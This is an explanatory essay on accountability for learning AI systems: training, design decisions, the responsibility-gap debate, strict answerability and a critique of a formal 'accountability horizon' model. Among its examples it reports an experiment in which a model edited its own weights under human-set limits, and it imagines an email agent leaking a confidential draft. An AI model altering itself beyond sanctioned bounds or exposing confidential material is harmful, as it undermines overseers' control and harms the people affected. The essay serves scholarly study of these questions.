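# Accountability for design decisions in self-learning AI systems, and the principle that humans stay in control

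## Self-learning systems, design decisions and three meanings of "humans stay in control"

A self-learning system gets its behaviour from training on data or experience, not from rules written by a programmer. Most spam filters work this way, as do many credit-scoring tools and every chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next). Such a system can therefore refuse a loan or misread a medical scan in a way that none of its makers chose or foresaw. The person affected may reasonably ask who is accountable. Companies and governments often reply with the principle that humans stay in control. People use this phrase to state a fact, to impose a duty or to say who is accountable, and they switch between these meanings without noticing.

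An invented bank that uses a trained model to approve or refuse loans is enough to show how the pieces fit together.

### How training works

The bank's engineers start with records of past loans. Each record *i* pairs a description of the borrower, x_i (income, debts, years in the current job), with the outcome, y_i, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The engineers then choose a model family f, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Together, these are written as θ. For a given θ, the formula turns a borrower's description into f_θ(x_i), a probability of repayment.

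The engineers also choose a loss L, a measure of how bad a prediction looks beside what really happened. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. If the model gave a borrower a 90% chance of repaying and she repaid, the loss is about 0.105. If she defaulted, it is about 2.303, some 22 times as much. Training is the search for the θ that makes the average loss over all n records as small as possible:

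minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

A program called an optimiser does the search. It starts from more or less arbitrary numbers, works out which direction to change each one to reduce the loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) gives the objective for far larger systems in nearly the same form. A loan model may have a dozen parameters and a language model billions, but no person writes θ in either case. People set up the rest of the process, which Dupoux and colleagues describe as an "assembly line" of engineers and data scientists who collect and clean the data and engineer each loss.

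### Fixed at release, or still learning

When the search ends, the bank can freeze θ and put the model to use. The same application will then get the same answer in March as in January. Or the bank can let the training carry on while the model is at work:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t; d_t)

Here d_t is the data that has just come in, the gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step in the opposite direction. Suppose the weight on "years in the current job" is 0.500, and the model predicted a 90% chance of repayment for a man with two years in his job, who then defaulted. In the simplest model of this type, logistic regression, the gradient for that weight is (0.9 − 0) × 2 = 1.8. With η at 0.01, the weight falls to 0.482. The borrower's default led to this change, and nobody at the bank chose the new value. The bank sees repayments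 only from people it lent to, so the model's earlier refusals affect what it can learn next.

In continued learning, a system's parameters change after it has gone into use, and its users and surroundings supply the training data. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the early example of Sony's robot dog AIBO, which went on sale in 1999. AIBO learned to respond to its owner's phrases and adapted its walk to the shape of the house.

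Today's large language models are mostly of the fixed kind. Once deployed, they learn "essentially nothing", in the words of Dupoux and colleagues, and if they no longer suit their surroundings, experts have to rebuild them with new data. Praising a chatbot's answer doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. Models stay fixed partly because of cost and partly because training on new material tends to overwrite what a model learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

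Fixed parameters do not guarantee fixed behaviour, though. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent (a language model set up to carry out tasks by taking actions) that saves what it learns from each job in an outside store of skills and consults the store on the next job, while θ never moves. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of test tasks from a group called the CLE Team, covers both routes with one formula:

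(θ_(n+1), s_(n+1)) = U_n(θ_n, s_n, e_n)

Here s is what the system keeps outside its parameters, such as notes and saved procedures, e is the new experience, and U is the rule that turns experience into change. When the model is frozen, only s changes. The CLE Team tested 17 combinations of model and software, with the models frozen, on professional assignments arranged in linked levels. The best, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, passed 47.67% of the 600 levels, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. That figure measures finished work, so it does not by itself show how much the saved notes contributed.

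A coding agent that saves a lesson from repairing one type of bug may also apply it later to bugs of another type, a risk that *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) sets out to measure. Similarly, a bank's assistant could note, after one difficult file, that contract workers should send older payslips, and that note could then influence how it handles the next hundred files. An inspector who compared the model's parameters θ from before and after the note was saved would find no difference.

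Tools and periodic retraining also make the distinction less clear. A frozen model that looks up interest rates will answer differently once the rates change. Developers also keep updating deployed models, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that each update may erode what earlier ones established. It describes a benchmark on which training a model on a sequence of new tasks weakened both its safety training and its general ability. If a developer trains the next version on conversations with the last one, users do supply training data, but with a delay.

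In the newest exception, a model edited its own weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems, and let it write new values directly, with the usual training methods blocked. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems the model had not seen. In five of the eight sessions the model withdrew its edit, and three smaller models from the same family either changed nothing or made edits that broke them. The Rio Times, in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), found no independent replication and noted that the researchers want a person to approve every model made this way. The result is unreviewed and covers only one family of models, so it doesn't overturn the general picture, but it does show that keeping a model's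 weights frozen is a choice developers make and could change.

The choice matters for accountability because it affects certification. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) names loss of certification as the main drawback of learning after release. Test reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one set of values for θ, so they no longer describe the system in use once those values change. But if θ is frozen and a recession changes who can repay, the bank's model will keep scoring applicants by the patterns of better years until somebody retrains it.

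### What people decide

No one writes θ, but people make a good many choices that shape it or limit what it can do. These are design decisions. For the loan model they might look like this:

| Design decision | What people settle | The bank's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What counts as an error, and how bad it is | A missed default weighs five times as much as a good borrower turned away |
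| Data | What the system learns from | Ten years of the bank's own loans |
| Model | Which family of formulas to fit | Logistic regression with twelve inputs |
| Tests | What to check before release | Error rates by age and region, but not by type of job contract |
| Permissions | What the system may do without a person | Refuse loans under €10,000; larger ones go to a loan officer |
| Update rule | Whether, when and from what it keeps learning | Refit every night on the latest repayments |
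| Stop conditions | What makes people switch it off | Suspend automatic refusals if they rise by five percentage points in a week |

Some of these choices hardly feel like choices. The team that never tested by contract type probably did not decide against it, and an engineer who leaves a setting at its default has accepted somebody else's decision. Both still count as choices, because the team could have done otherwise and the result would have differed.

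A system that keeps learning still depends on design decisions, but those decisions fix different things. When the bank chooses a nightly refit, it chooses a procedure for producing future parameters without knowing what they will be. In the self-rewriting experiment, Fan and colleagues capped each session at 20 runs of the model and 200 pieces of code and put some layers off limits. In the sessions that produced the best result, they also tested each edit on reserved problems before the model could submit it. The model wrote the new values, but people had already decided the permissions, the tests and much of the update rule.

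### Accountability and its neighbours

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, gives the standard definition of accountability, which is more precise than everyday use tends to be. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

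If the bank posted its model's code on a website, that would be transparency, which Bovens regards as useful to accountability but not sufficient for it, because no particular forum has to examine what the bank posted. Consequences can be less formal than fines. He counts having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and he includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get things put right. Consequences only have to be possible, whether or not any follow. His definition also concerns the actor's *conduct*, which is why design decisions are so important here. A banker can be asked to justify training the model on old loans or refitting it every night, but no banker can justify a weight of 0.482 taken alone.

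People often use "accountability" to mean three other things: moral responsibility, liability and answerability. A wrongly refused loan shows how they differ. Suppose a nurse who works on short contracts applies for a €6,000 loan that she would have repaid. The bank's model turns her down because frequent job changes were associated with default in the bank's old records, although nobody at the bank decided to refuse nurses.

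Suppose she complains to a financial ombudsman. The bank is the actor and the ombudsman is the forum. He asks why the bank never tested for error by contract type, hears its reasons, and judges them. The consequences could include four remedies that *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) lists from earlier work: correcting the error (she gets the loan), compensating her, sanctioning those responsible, and guaranteeing that it won't happen again, perhaps through a new test. The ombudsman might instead find that the bank tested with proper care and was unlucky. The bank would still have been accountable, because it had to explain itself to someone with the standing to judge.

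Moral responsibility is about whether anyone is a fitting target of blame or praise. Helping to cause an outcome is not enough, since both the model and the clerk who typed in the applicant's form did that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts require at least three things: a causal link that includes some control over the outcome, the ability to know what might follow, and the freedom to act differently. A head of lending who saw figures showing that the model misjudged contract workers, and released it anyway, meets all three conditions. If no reasonable test would have exposed the pattern, perhaps nobody meets them all.

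Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Liability and blame can each exist without the other. A statute may make lenders pay for wrongful refusals however careful they were. The head of lending may be fully to blame, yet the bank may owe the nurse nothing if the law gives her no claim or if she found the same loan elsewhere the next day and lost no money.

Answerability is the last of the four and the hardest to define, because some scholars treat it as the core of accountability. The word is more useful in a narrower sense, meaning that someone owes others an explanation and a response for an outcome, even without being to blame for it. The nurse can fairly expect the bank to tell her why it refused her and to look again, even if no ombudsman exists and no employee did anything wrong. A letter that gives the reason and offers a fresh review meets this demand,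 though no forum has judged the bank and nobody has paid anything.

### Three readings of one principle

"Humans stay in control" can mean three things. As a *factual claim*, it means that people do control AI, because they design it. As a *duty to keep control*, it means that people must preserve their ability to direct, correct and stop a system. As an *assignment of responsibility*, it means that a person or organisation answers for the system whatever it does. Any of these can hold while the others fail, as the loan model shows.

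A hypothetical small lender uses a model with twelve weights, built by its two founders. They can predict most refusals, overrule any of them, and switch the model off quickly. No law, contract or policy obliges them to keep that ability, and they could let the model update itself every night without supervision whenever they chose. Refused applicants have nobody to complain to, and the loan terms make them bear the risk of every error. The factual claim that humans stay in control is therefore true of this lender, but no duty to keep control binds it and no rule makes anyone answer for the refusals. The view that the founders ought to keep control and ought to answer for refusals is a good argument for introducing both rules, but it doesn't show that either is in force.

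Suppose a regulator requires every lender to be able to correct and stop its models. One large bank's model has refitted itself every night for three years. The people who understood it have left, and no one dares switch it off because that would also bring down the payment system. The factual claim that humans stay in control is false in this case, but the bank still has a duty to keep control and is breaching it. Because the regulator's rule covers only switches and staffing, the bank may pay a fine for the missing safeguard while nobody has to explain or repair a particular loan refusal.

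In the last case, a credit union rents a sealed model from a supplier. It can't see the parameters, change them, or suspend the model before the contract runs out, and no rule requires that it be able to. But under national law, a lender is responsible for every credit decision made in its name, however it is made. The credit union therefore has to respond when the nurse complains, even though it doesn't control the model and has no duty to obtain control. People who believe in responsibility gaps, where a learning machine causes harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, would say that the law can make someone pay here without finding anyone at fault.

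The readings also need different evidence. To check the factual claim, one would watch staff try to predict, correct and stop the model, and would need a standard for how much control is enough, which philosophers discuss under the name of meaningful human control. To check the duty to keep control, one reads the rules to see whether it exists and inspects practice to see whether anyone complies. To check the assignment of responsibility, one identifies the party that must answer to the forum. A company that cites its legal liability as proof that it controls its model is therefore offering evidence for the wrong claim. So is a regulator who cites an off switch when the nurse asks who will put her refusal right.

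## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

The nurse's refused loan left open whether anyone at the bank deserved blame. Some philosophers think that harms caused by learning machines will often leave nobody to blame, however thorough the investigation. The argument that started the debate comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and it has four premises and a conclusion:

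1. People can fairly be responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control its particular acts.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.
4. Society will not give such machines up.
5. So for some harms, no one is responsible.

The control condition comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. As Matthias reads it, an agent is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action, can decide freely, and has suitable alternatives. With ordinary machines, he thinks the operating manual determines who has this control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, although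 its manual is unwritten. A man who burns down his house with a normally burning candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

Sometimes neither party is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society absorbs the loss, as it does with other accidents, through taxes and insurance. He accepts that harm without a culprit isn't new, but claims that learning machines produce a growing class of such harms and that it would be unjust to blame the usual people for them.

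He then gives the Mars vehicle software that learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, the vehicle stores a picture of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to steer from then on. When it falls into a hole, it is acting on experience it gathered on Mars, and no operator's command sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, since similar ground usually looks similar.

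His next case is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward for short waits). One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait.

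Matthias also discusses a system that learned to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. A false alarm can do a healthy patient serious financial and emotional harm, yet Matthias thinks the programmer did the best he could. Having an expert check every diagnosis would defeat the purpose of the system, which is intended for places with no senior pathologist.

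Finally, Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power. The dog runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched the dog on, or nobody is responsible.

The cancer case fits the argument badly. The programmer chose which type of mistake the system would favour, and everyone knew its limits beforehand, so the false alarm follows from a design decision that the system's makers can try to defend. The vehicle, the lift and the dog fit better because each learns while in use.

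### From coder to "creator of software organisms"

The cases draw on a short history of programming in which programmers gradually give up control. A traditional programmer writes every statement, can inspect the whole program at any moment, and is to blame for every error in it. Someone who builds an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, no longer decides the order in which the program works through them, but can still read and correct each rule. A neural network has a large table of weights instead of readable rules, so its maker can find out what it has learned only by testing it.

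Reinforcement learning during use also removes the boundary between training and operation. Matthias describes sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, which must adapt when a week-long conference changes the traffic and again when it ends. They learn by trial and error, so their maker has to permit some errors. Tests don't establish what the system has learned either, because its weights keep changing. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution produces the program, so even the code has no human author. Robots and software agents also act out of their makers' sight, and a maker may hear of a fault long after it happened.

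By this stage, Matthias writes, the programmer has changed from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". Part of the control has passed to the machine's surroundings, including its users, whose influence no one can predict.

*Learning robots interacting with humans*, a 2008 article by Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini, explains the unpredictability more exactly. Any machine that learns from experience relies on background hypotheses, which are conjectures. The bank's loan model, for instance, relies on the hypothesis that next year's borrowers will resemble those in the old records, and a recession could prove it wrong.

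Today's large language models mostly do not learn during operation, as Dupoux and colleagues point out, although Matthias predicted that practically useful machines would have to. His point about neural networks has held up much better, since nobody can tell from billions of weights what a model will do with a new request.

### Sparrow's version

The philosopher Robert Sparrow used similar reasoning in *Killer Robots* (2007) and reached a different conclusion. He asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that we would call a war crime if a soldier did it. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the manufacturer, the programmers or the commanding officer, because none of them controls what the weapon does, and that punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires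 that someone can be held responsible for such crimes.

Matthias considers it unrealistic to do without learning machines, and argues that morality and law should adapt. Sparrow disagrees about weapons, and treats the responsibility gap as a reason to do without weapons that learn. His conclusion depends on a special moral condition for killing in war, so it doesn't justify banning other learning machines, such as lifts.

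### Does responsibility require control?

A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, yet most people would hold her responsible, because she knew the risk and chose to drive. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses this case to argue against Matthias and Sparrow. Similarly, an officer who arms a child soldier can't control whom the child shoots, but he is responsible for having given the child a gun. People who put a learning machine to use knowing that it may cause harm can also be responsible for that harm.

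Matthias could reply that the driver did have control earlier, when she got into the car. That seems right, and it preserves the control condition. But it also weakens his argument, because the makers and operators of learning machines have this earlier control too. The bank decided to release its model, and the lift company decided to sell a lift that experiments on its passengers. Even the original Mars example looks less clear, because the technician's excuse doesn't automatically cover whoever decided that the vehicle should keep moving through a sandstorm.

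Professional duties support the same conclusion. A surgeon's role requires her to guard against harm during operations, even if she can't control every bleed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that developers have a greater duty to consider what could go wrong when they can't predict exactly what their system will decide. A developer who neglects this duty is at fault in the ordinary way, but responsibility is harder to assign when a developer fulfils it and still causes harm.

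The law often makes people pay for harm that wasn't their fault, under what is called strict liability. Strict liability statutes show that liability doesn't require control over the particular act. This answers Matthias's argument about liability but not about blame, since a person can be liable without deserving blame. He treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his article, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Marino and Tamburrini (2006) also discuss both in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, but they write of "shaping" policies for ascribing responsibility. On that view, who is responsible for a learning robot is partly for people to decide, given what they can and cannot predict.

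### Foreseeing a type of harm

Much of the case against Matthias rests on the difference between foreseeing a single act and foreseeing a type of act. The bank could not have foreseen that its model would refuse this particular nurse, but it could have foreseen that a model trained on old loans might misjudge some group of borrowers. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar argument that users of self-driving cars know, or ought to know, that a car could hit a cyclist, even though nobody knows when or where.

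Matthias anticipated part of this objection in two footnotes. In one, he accepts that a manufacturer might be to blame for *selling* a learning lift if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. This is still a large concession, because selling the lift is a human decision, and it may not matter much to the stranded executive whether the company is to blame for that decision or for the half-hour wait.

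In the other footnote, Matthias considers statistical prediction. A company may know that 97% of its lifts work within 1% of their best performance, but he says this doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help with responsibility. He asks for too much. Suppose that one call in 100,000 leads to a wait of over half an hour, and that a building's lifts answer 10,000 calls a day. The manufacturer can't predict who will wait that long, but it knows this will happen about 36 times a year. It can decide whether that is acceptable, and it can add a rule that no call waits longer than five minutes. Since it can predict how often these waits will happen and prevent them, it can't claim that it had no control.

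Whether a type of harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. Anyone can foresee that a machine may hurt someone, but almost no one could foresee that a robot dog would learn to gallop on the carpet to save its battery. A sensible test is whether the description would have helped the maker choose a precaution. "The dog may run into a child at speed" passes, because Sony could limit the dog's speed indoors. If no description available at the time would have helped, it is hard to see what the maker did wrong. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain when the consequences are unforeseeable.

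Even when the type of harm is foreseeable, knowing that a risk exists isn't enough to make someone blameworthy for taking it. The epileptic driver seems blameworthy because she took an *unreasonable* risk. If she had been free of seizures for many years and her doctor had cleared her to drive, most people would call the accident bad luck. Similarly, a lift company may not be to blame for stranding someone when a safeguard fails if it had tested its product, warned its customers and set a maximum wait.

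So Matthias's responsibility gap is real but narrower than he thought. It covers harms of a type that nobody could have foreseen, and harms that resulted from a reasonable risk despite reasonable precautions, but not every act that nobody predicted.

### Could the machine be responsible, or could people do without it?

Few writers defend the idea that today's machines are responsible for what they do. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects this idea because blame makes sense only if it can affect its target, physically or mentally. The chapter doesn't rule out that future machines could be responsible. It uses a thought experiment, in which a scientist replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, to suggest that it is too early to dismiss the possibility of artificial pain. Feeling pain would still not be enough to make a machine responsible,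 since a dog feels pain and nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

The claim that society cannot give up learning machines is weaker than it looks, because society can restrict them instead. The bank can freeze its model, let it approve loans but not refuse them, or have a loan officer decide all borderline cases. Matthias is probably right that people will not do without automated diagnosis or traffic control, but that doesn't mean they have to accept every such system in its least controllable form. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that whether a responsibility gap arises at all depends on such choices.

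### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias asks whom we can blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that this is only one of four separate problems. The table gives their definitions of all four, with examples from lending.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for wrongdoing because of intention, knowledge or control | Nobody at the bank could have foreseen the nurse's refusal |
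| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | The loan officer can't tell the nurse why the model refused her |
| Public accountability | Public agencies that can explain their actions to a public forum | A state-owned lender uses a contractor's model that public auditors can't examine |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers watch default rates and never ask who is being refused unfairly |

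Their "moral accountability" is close to answerability, and their "public accountability" is Bovens's relationship between actor and forum, applied to public bodies.

These gaps also have causes other than learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car with an automated driving system. One company builds the car, others supply the software and the machine learning, other drivers' trips supply the data, and public agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. A crash might have been avoidable, yet each party may have a good excuse. Large bureaucracies produced the same problem of many hands long before machine learning. AI adds opacity, which makes it harder to show that anyone intended, foresaw or controlled the result.

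Suppose a new law makes the bank compensate every borrower it wrongly refuses. The nurse gets her money, but the loan officer still can't explain the decision, and the bank may treat the payments as a cost of doing business. If the bank instead installs software that explains each refusal, the officer can tell the nurse that her short contracts counted against her, but she may have nowhere to complain, and the engineers may not care. If an inquiry finds that one manager hid a bad test result, people can blame him, but his colleagues may decide that preventing harm was his job alone.

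Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the hope that better technology will fix everything "technical solutionism", and the same hope about new liability rules "legal solutionism". But they think the four gaps are connected, so work on one can help with another. For example, an explanation of why the nurse was refused might show that the bank skipped an obvious test, which would be a reason for blame. But somebody has to ask for the explanation and act on it. They propose designing for meaningful human control, which includes the people and institutions around a system as well as its software.

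### Philosophers who doubt the gap, and one who welcomes some

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise about control. He argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, even if she can't control how, because the harm wouldn't have happened if she hadn't sent the weapon. This is a good reply to the claim that commanders have no control at all. By itself, though, it doesn't show that she is to blame, because the harm may have been one that no reasonable commander would have expected.

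Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that responsibility is simply present or absent. He distinguishes attributability, answerability and accountability, and argues that these practices give us ways to respond when AI causes harm, including holding the AI itself to account in a limited sense by sanctioning it and correcting its behaviour. This may well prevent further harm, but it is less convincing as a way to hold anyone responsible for harm already done. Retraining the loan model changes what it does, but the model can't give the nurse a justification for the refusal, and she may reasonably want one from someone.

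In a 2022 article, Peter Königs thinks that defenders of the idea of responsibility gaps have not adequately explained exactly when the gaps occur or why anyone should worry about them. He tries to allay both the worry about bad consequences and Sparrow's worry about just war. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also presents the gaps as little cause for worry. If the purpose of blame is prevention, a programmer may achieve it by repairing the fault, without anyone being punished. Other practices can also affirm the victim's worth, if that is what blame is for, as a funeral does for a dead soldier.

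Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the best reasons to worry. Designers and operators who can always escape blame have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. People who can't find a proper target for their anger may become cynical about justice or look for a scapegoat. In 2016, John Danaher described part of this problem as a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot but nobody deserves to be punished.

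Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His 2022 article on tragic choices concerns decisions in which every option wrongs somebody, such as which of two patients gets the last bed in intensive care. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years, and leaving the decision to a machine could spare them that. The argument is humane, but it applies only to genuine dilemmas, and hospitals could easily describe ordinary shortages as dilemmas to avoid answering for them. The bank's refusal to lend to the nurse was not a tragic choice, because it could have lent her the money and been repaid.

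### Answering for harm without being at fault

The doubters don't settle cases in which everyone took proper care and the machine still did harm. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks that someone can still owe the victim an answer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies his account of *strict moral answerability* to AI agents. "Strict" has the same sense as in law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence.

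Baum and colleagues give the example of a professor who heads a research group and puts an AI agent in charge of her correspondence. It sorts messages, declines unimportant requests and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She can't approve each one without making the agent pointless, so she sets its rules, values and limits in advance, reviews what it has done, and revises the rules. Suppose she does all of this well, and the agent still exposes a confidential draft through an exchange unlike any it has handled before. She isn't to blame, but Baum and colleagues say she must answer to the colleague whose draft it was.

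The philosopher David Shoemaker would disagree, because on his view people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. The professor had no such opportunity, on this view, because she couldn't foresee the leak. Kiener accepts the requirement but thinks the professor met it. Although she couldn't act against the leak when it happened, she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. Protecting confidential work was part of her role, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaks. Someone who takes good precautions is still obliged to answer for a leak that happens anyway.

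To answer, in this sense, is to give reasons. The professor may justify the agent's conduct by showing that nothing was wrong with it. She may offer an excuse, admitting that her rules had a gap but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known about it. She may argue that the harm fell outside her role, or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these applies, she can acknowledge the harm or apologise. Blame becomes an issue only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. Her colleague is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

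This account fits Matthias better than one might expect. He starts his article with two meanings of responsibility. In the first sense, a responsible person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. In the second, she is a fitting target for reactions such as resentment and praise. Under strict answerability, responsibility in the first sense remains after a learning machine causes harm, even if no one is responsible in the second.

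This account is weakest where nobody could have foreseen even the type of harm, because Kiener's argument relies on an earlier opportunity to guard against that type. It also doesn't settle who pays compensation, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge, and a victim may find an explanation a poor substitute for money. Baum and colleagues also set aside systems in which several agents act for several people. Documented rules and regular reviews could become a performance that changes nothing, which they call oversight theatre. Still, for the nurse, this account would be a real improvement on hearing that the model decided and nobody is responsible.

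### A theorem about the limits of accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to establish the responsibility gap mathematically in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint released in April. They claim to prove that no scheme for dividing up responsibility can meet four basic conditions once AI agents are autonomous enough and work in a loop with people.

Their model is a group of people and AI agents who influence one another. A *mixed cycle* is a loop of influence with at least one person and at least one machine in it. For example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose notes go back to the diagnostic model. For each type of outcome, a scheme gives every member i of the group a share of responsibility, ρ_i. The four conditions, or axioms, are:

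- Attributability: a member has a share only if its actions had a causal effect on the outcome.
- Foreseeability: a member's share can't exceed its foresight, ρ_i ≤ κ_i, where κ_i is the probability of that type of outcome given what the member does and knows.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some minimum above zero.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The model represents each AI agent's autonomy with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how much the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The model multiplies the two numbers for each agent, and Λ is the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop. According to a lemma, no member's foresight exceeds 1 − Λ for outcomes produced by the loop as a whole.

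The rest is short. By Attributability, only the k members of the loop can have a share in such an outcome. By Foreseeability, each share is at most 1 − Λ, so together they come to at most k(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1. No scheme can therefore work if

k(1 − Λ) < 1, that is, if Λ > 1 − 1/k

The proof doesn't need Non-Vacuity. The threshold, called the "Accountability Horizon", is about 0.667 for a loop of three. In an invented trading firm with Λ = 0.621, the shares could total up to 1.137, enough to cover all the responsibility. If Λ rises to 0.700, the maximum falls to 0.900, and at least a tenth of the responsibility is assigned to no one. More audits or transparency help only if they reduce the agents' autonomy. If information flows only one way, from machines to the people who review their work, there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply.

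The algebra is correct, but the lemma and the axioms are much less secure. The lemma's conclusion, that members can't give a high probability to a *type of outcome*, doesn't follow from the fact that they can't predict an autonomous agent's *actions*. A casino can't predict any spin of the roulette wheel, yet it can be almost certain of making a profit over the year. Matthias's argument has the same weakness.

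Foreseeability and Completeness also conflict in ordinary accidents that don't involve AI. Suppose someone reads a text message while driving, and the chance of hitting someone on that trip is 1 in 10,000. If she hits a cyclist, Foreseeability limits her share of the responsibility to 0.0001. Unless someone else foresaw the crash, nearly all the responsibility belongs to no one. The example also casts doubt on the companion claim that a workable scheme always exists below the threshold. The proof of that claim requires the members' foresight to add up to at least 1, an assumption that Tibebu and Shemtaga take from a legal test of causation instead of deriving it from their model.

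The model assigns shares of responsibility to machines as well as people. In its hospital example, the loop contains one doctor and two AI models, and it counts as governable because its Λ, 0.175, is far below the threshold. But the doctor's share can't exceed 0.825, so the AI models must bear at least 0.175 of the responsibility. If machines can't bear responsibility, as Matthias assumes, no loop with only one person can satisfy the axioms unless Λ is zero.

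Real institutions don't follow these axioms closely. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm, so their liabilities add up to more than 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule in support of Completeness because it leaves no part of the loss unassigned, but the rule fits better with Baum and colleagues' view that responsibility "is not a pie" and that two parties can both be fully answerable. Strict liability doesn't limit responsibility to what someone foresaw. Insurance pays for accidents that were nobody's fault. An ombudsman who asks the bank to explain itself doesn't need to calculate the bank's share of responsibility.

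Tibebu and Shemtaga also examine what happens when the axioms change. If a scheme has to assign only 90% of the responsibility, the threshold rises from 0.667 to 0.7 for a loop of three. If it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, they say the impossibility disappears, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions. Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups agree perfectly with the theorem, but the tests use the theorem's own formula to calculate the shortfall. They acknowledge that the tests check whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes any real system.

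The theorem does identify a risk worth taking seriously. People and machines that keep reacting to one another can produce results that none of them expected. One practical suggestion is to stop AI agents from adapting to their reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. But the model leaves out the people best placed to follow that advice. In the model, outsiders have no share in what a loop produces, because nothing they do changes the rules its members follow. In a real hospital, the developers who trained the diagnostic model and the managers who connected it to the doctor's notes made those rules.

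## The argument that control over AI is a human design choice

Developers and managers, who are missing from Tibebu and Shemtaga's model, are central to Deborah Johnson's reply to Matthias in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014). She argues that machines for which nobody is responsible will exist only if people build them and then agree that nobody has to answer for them. If she is right, people control AI at least in the sense that they choose whether to have a learning machine and on what terms, even if they cannot predict what it will do.

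### De George and "computer error"

Johnson's article is a response to the business ethicist Richard De George. De George complained in *Computers, Ethics and Business* (1998) that people talk as if computers were responsible for what goes wrong, so that no one is to blame. His later book, *The Ethics of Information Technology and Business* (2003), calls this the Myth of Amoral Computing and Information Technology. A shop assistant who blames a wrong bill on "computer error" is repeating the myth. De George grants that it is partly true, because a computer is not a moral being and can't be at fault. The shop assistant may not be at fault either, but De George thinks that "somewhere in the process some human being is at fault".

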